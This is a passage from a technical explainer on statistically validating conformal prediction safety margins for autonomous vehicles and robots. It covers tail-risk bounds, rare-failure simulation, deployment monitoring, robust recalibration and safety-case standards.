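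The engineer can get a clearer answer by pooling the data, splitting them at random many times and averaging the coverage. An average well below the target points to a programming error, such as picking the wrong rank. But random splitting makes the two parts exchangeable, so this check can't show whether next month's traffic will resemble the recordings. It also wouldn't reveal that the predictor had trained on the same sessions, because the errors would then be too small in both parts.

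The test should count drives or flights, not frames, because frames from the same drive depend on one another, like the samples in the refuelling test. If each of $d$ drives provides $k$ frames and misses within a drive have a correlation of $r$, the frames are worth about

$$\frac{dk}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent ones. With 30 drives of 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, that is 59 instead of 3,000. At 93.3% coverage, the margin of error grows from about 1 point to more than 6. All the frames from a drive also have to go into the same part of the data, or the test will contain near-copies of the calibration cases.

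Chang and Ahmed followed this principle in their simulated driving test. Its 50 scenarios came from only 30 sessions, so they estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole sessions. The resulting intervals for the change in clearance generally included zero, even though the test contained thousands of planning moments.

### Putting a bound on an observed tail average

A CVaR calculated from test runs can be too low because few of the runs fall in the tail, so the engineer needs an upper confidence bound.

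Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, derive a bound from the largest loss in the test, $M$. Suppose that more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all possible runs had a loss above $M$. The chance that $n$ independent test runs would all avoid that share is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, then, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of future runs will be worse than $M$. If those runs all have the maximum possible loss $B$ and the others have a loss of $M$, the expected loss is at most

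$$(1-\varepsilon)M+\varepsilon B .$$

Akella and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. When $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the tail, their minimisation simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta \;\le\; M+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\beta}\,(B-M).$$

The table shows this bound at 95% confidence if the largest recorded shortfall is 0.5 m and the maximum possible is 2 m.

| Test runs | Runs in worst tenth | Bound on CVaR at 90% | Runs in worst hundredth | Bound on CVaR at 99% |
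|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 | 0.80 m | 1.5 | 2.00 m |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.54 m | 10 | 0.95 m |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 m | 100 | 0.54 m |

With 150 runs, the bound at the 99% level equals the maximum loss, so the test provides no information about that tail. The method also applies to entropic value-at-risk, where 150 runs give a bound of about 1.6 m at the 90% level.

The bound is simple, but it depends only on the largest loss and can never fall below it. Longer tests tend to contain worse runs, so more data can raise the bound. Quantile Risk Control, which uses the whole sorted list of losses, is usually a better choice when moderate losses are common.

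Akella and colleagues draw each run's starting position and settings uniformly from the permitted range, so their bound applies to uniformly random situations. If a vehicle meets heavy traffic more often than in these runs, its CVaR on the road could be higher. The engineer should draw test runs in the proportions expected in use, or reweight them afterwards.

### When no test run fails

If a vehicle fails with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

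$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No failures in $n$ runs therefore limits the failure rate to about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. With one failure the limit is about $4.7/n$, and with two it is about $6.3/n$.

Under this rule, the planner in Natraj and colleagues' quadrotor test could still have a true failure rate of 3% or more. Every plan it returned at a 90% coverage target reached the goal safely, but there were only 100 test problems. To show that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per million drives, a company would need about three million drives with no fatal crash, or 4.7 million if there was one. If the company changes the planner or the margin, it has a new system and has to argue that the earlier drives still count.

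### Simulating rare failures

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs by making dangerous events more common in the simulator. Suppose pedestrians turn back in one of every 10,000 crossings. The engineer makes them turn back in half of 1,000 simulated crossings, and 100 of those 500 end in a collision. Each collision gets a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$ to correct for the extra danger, so the estimated collision rate is

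$$\frac{100\times0.0002}{1000}=0.00002,$$

or two in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need 50,000 crossings to produce one such collision on average.

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead of estimating their rate. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it to test an aircraft collision avoidance system. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor noise or another aircraft's manoeuvres. It is rewarded for causing a failure and penalised for using unlikely disturbances, so it searches for the most probable way to make the system fail. Engineers can then fix that weakness and search again. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the system is safe, since the algorithm may have missed a failure.

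Both methods depend on the simulator. If real pedestrians turn back ten times as often as assumed, the true collision rate in the example is two in 10,000. The engineer can correct the estimate by reweighting the existing simulations. But changing the weights can't correct a simulator in which pedestrians turn back too slowly, or in which children never run out from between parked cars.

### Do the assumptions hold in use?

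A margin that passes a held-out test may still fail at night or in another city. Engineers can check for this by measuring coverage separately for each kind of scene, but each group will be small. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately with a single predicted future, coverage in Boston was 44 out of 50, or 88%. The Wilson interval runs from 76% to 94%, which is too wide to show whether coverage met the 90% target. The corrections were more informative, at 0.15 m in Pittsburgh, 0.66 m in Boston and 2.70 m in Singapore. The pooled correction of 1.43 m was far more than Pittsburgh needed and too little for Singapore.

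Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If an engineer tests 20 kinds of scene at the 5% level, on average one will look bad even when nothing is wrong. Engineers usually set a stricter threshold for each group, then retest any suspicious group on new data.

After deployment, the vehicle can compare its predictions with what happened a few seconds later. Suppose the target is 5% miscoverage and 12 of the next 100 drives contain a miss. If the true rate were still 5%, the chance of at least 12 would be about 0.4%. But an operator who repeats this calculation after every drive will eventually get a result this unlikely by chance, even if the rate hasn't changed.

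A betting test lets the operator check the results after every drive. The operator starts with 1 point, triples the total after each drive with a miss and multiplies it by about 0.895 after each drive without one. At a 5% miss rate the bet is fair, so the chance that the total will ever reach 20 is at most one in 20. Twelve misses in 100 drives bring the total to about 30, which is good evidence that conditions have changed. The total takes roughly 40 drives to reach 20 if the miss rate triples and roughly 300 if it doubles.

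This simple version assumes that the margin's true miss rate is 5%, but a small calibration set can make the rate a few points higher even when traffic has not changed. Vovk and his colleagues developed exact versions, called conformal test martingales, which rank each new error among all the earlier ones.

Tests on the inputs can give an earlier warning. An engineer can train a classifier to distinguish calibration scenes from recent ones, and if it does better than guessing on new examples, the scenes have changed. The change may be harmless, such as new advertisements at bus stops. The test can also miss a change in how pedestrians behave if the scenes look the same as before.

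Engineers can also test a system under a deliberate shift. Suganda and Hu changed the prediction errors during each run from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 to a mixture with much heavier tails, with errors of up to 0.75 m. Their full method had two collisions in 100 runs, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.6% to 7% for its collision rate. They tested the competing replanning rules with the same obstacles and random seeds. Comparing the methods run by run made the difference from the other rules statistically significant with only 100 runs. Such a test provides evidence only about the kind of shift the engineer thought to include.

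### When a new margin changes behaviour

Changing the margin can itself invalidate the calibration data, because people react to how the car drives. The method by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, which adds an allowance for that reaction before each change of plan, uses adversarially robust conformal prediction. This technique guarantees coverage even if the new case differs from the recorded ones by up to a stated amount. Let $r_j$ be the current margin and $q_j$ the conformal margin measured while driving with it. If changing the margin by 1 m can raise the prediction error by at most $\kappa$ metres, the next margin must satisfy

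$$r_{j+1}\;\ge\;q_j+\kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j| .$$

For a reduction, the smallest solution is

$$r_{j+1}=\frac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

Suppose the current margin is 2 m, the measured one is 0.8 m and $\kappa=0.5$. The car can't switch straight to 0.8 m, because the change of 1.2 m could add 0.6 m to the error. The formula gives a margin of 1.2 m, which is the measured 0.8 m plus an allowance of 0.4 m for the 0.8 m change from the current margin. The engineer then collects new drives at 1.2 m and repeats the calculation.

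In one simulation, a pedestrian moved away from the car, but the predictor ignored this reaction. The target was 90% coverage, with 1,000 drives before each update. The robust method settled on a margin of about 0.78, against a required separation of 0.8, and kept coverage at the target. When the margin was recalibrated without the allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin had settled. Coverage also collapsed with a fixed margin of about 0.54. Some of these misses may have been harmless, since the pedestrian always moved away from the car.

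In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. Its margin fell from 8 m to 3.82 m after one update and to 1.02 m after five, and its score for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. Every method compared, including those without the robust allowance, avoided all collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The result therefore shows that the robust method can shrink a margin while coverage stays above 90%, but not that its allowance prevented any collisions.

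The proof that the margin converges requires $\kappa$ below one third, but the quadcopter test used 0.6. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also used the largest of the five margins calculated for individual quadcopters, which protects against each one at the 90% level but not against all five at once. The 95% confidence applies to each update separately. For 95% confidence in 20 updates together, an engineer could require 99.75% for each one, which is feasible with 1,000 drives per update.

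### Which results to report together

A single safety measure can make a bad system look good, because there is usually an easy way to improve that measure while making others worse.

| Measure | How a bad system can score well |
|---|---|
| Average loss | It rarely crashes, but its crashes are severe |
| Tail loss | It hardly ever moves |
| Progress | It takes dangerous shortcuts |
| Refusals to plan | It always returns a plan, safe or not |
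| False certificates | It hardly ever issues a certificate |

Work by Natraj and colleagues on conformal constraint tightening, which shrinks the free space and the goal region by the conformal margin, shows why several measures are necessary. They report coverage, the share of problems for which the planner finds a plan, and the share of those plans that reach the goal safely. In one test, a simulated car moved 5% to 20% more slowly than its model predicted. As the coverage target or the model error increased, the planner found fewer plans, but those it found were more reliable than plans made without a margin.

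The rate of safe completion counts only the plans that the planner returned. Suppose a narrow margin produces plans for 95 of 100 tasks and 76 succeed, while a wide margin produces plans for 60 and all succeed. The wide margin has the better rate, 100% against 80%, but it completes 16 fewer tasks. The better choice depends on what happens when the planner returns no plan, which is less serious for a delivery robot that can wait than for a car halfway across a junction. The planner may also return no plan only because it ran out of time. Natraj and colleagues stopped their search after 2,000 iterations for the car and 75,000 for the quadrotor, so some of the unsolved problems may have had a safe solution.

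Refusals also weaken the guarantee for the remaining cases. If misses occur in at most a share $\eta$ of all cases and the system accepts a share $a$, misses can occur in up to $\eta/a$ of the accepted cases. With 5% miscoverage and a single predicted future, Chang and Ahmed's method certified 40.7% of the test sessions, so its guarantee would have allowed about 12% of the certificates to be false. In the test, only one of the 61 certificates was false.

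Averages over successful runs can also mislead because they leave out the hardest scenes, as in the crowd test by Yang and colleagues. In Suganda and Hu's test with changing errors, the robot with a basic safety filter had the shortest average path, at 46.0 m, compared with 53.4 m for the full method. But the first average comes from only three successful runs and the second from 86.

A single score can also combine safety and progress. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) describes how signal temporal logic, a formal language for tasks with deadlines, assigns each run a number that is positive when the run meets the specification. Suppose a robot must always stay at least 1 m from people and enter a goal area within 30 seconds. If its closest approach is 1.3 m and it gets 0.5 m inside the goal area in time, the score is the smaller of the two margins, 0.3 m. A robot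 that stops 20 m short of the goal scores −20 m, however safe it was. An engineer can then bound the CVaR of the negated score. But stopping 20 m short counts as far worse than hitting somebody, so separate results for safety and progress are still necessary.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe a test or pass mark. ISO 21448, which covers hazards caused by the limits of systems that work as designed, groups scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazards and show through testing that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

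A conformal margin can support one part of that argument. Suppose a company claims that its car injures pedestrians in fewer than one in a million drives in one city, in daylight and at up to 50 km/h. The company can use held-out drives to test whether the margin has the stated miscoverage, and monitor by district and weather to check whether the calibration data still represent the traffic. It then needs simulations, track tests and driving records to estimate how often a miss leads to an injury, as in the staged estimate for aircraft landings. It also has to consider injuries without a miss, such as when the brakes fail or the camera never detects the pedestrian.

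The methods suit different parts of ISO 21448. Importance sampling can estimate the risk from a known hazard, while adaptive stress testing can turn some unknown hazards into known ones. Neither can find a hazard that the simulator leaves out, so developers also need road tests and reports from vehicles in use.

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case remain true after deployment. The betting test could serve as one. If its total passes 20 during a wet autumn, the company no longer has good evidence that its calibration data represent current traffic. The company could then restrict the cars to dry weather until it has recorded enough wet drives to recalibrate the margin, and test the new margin on separate drives.
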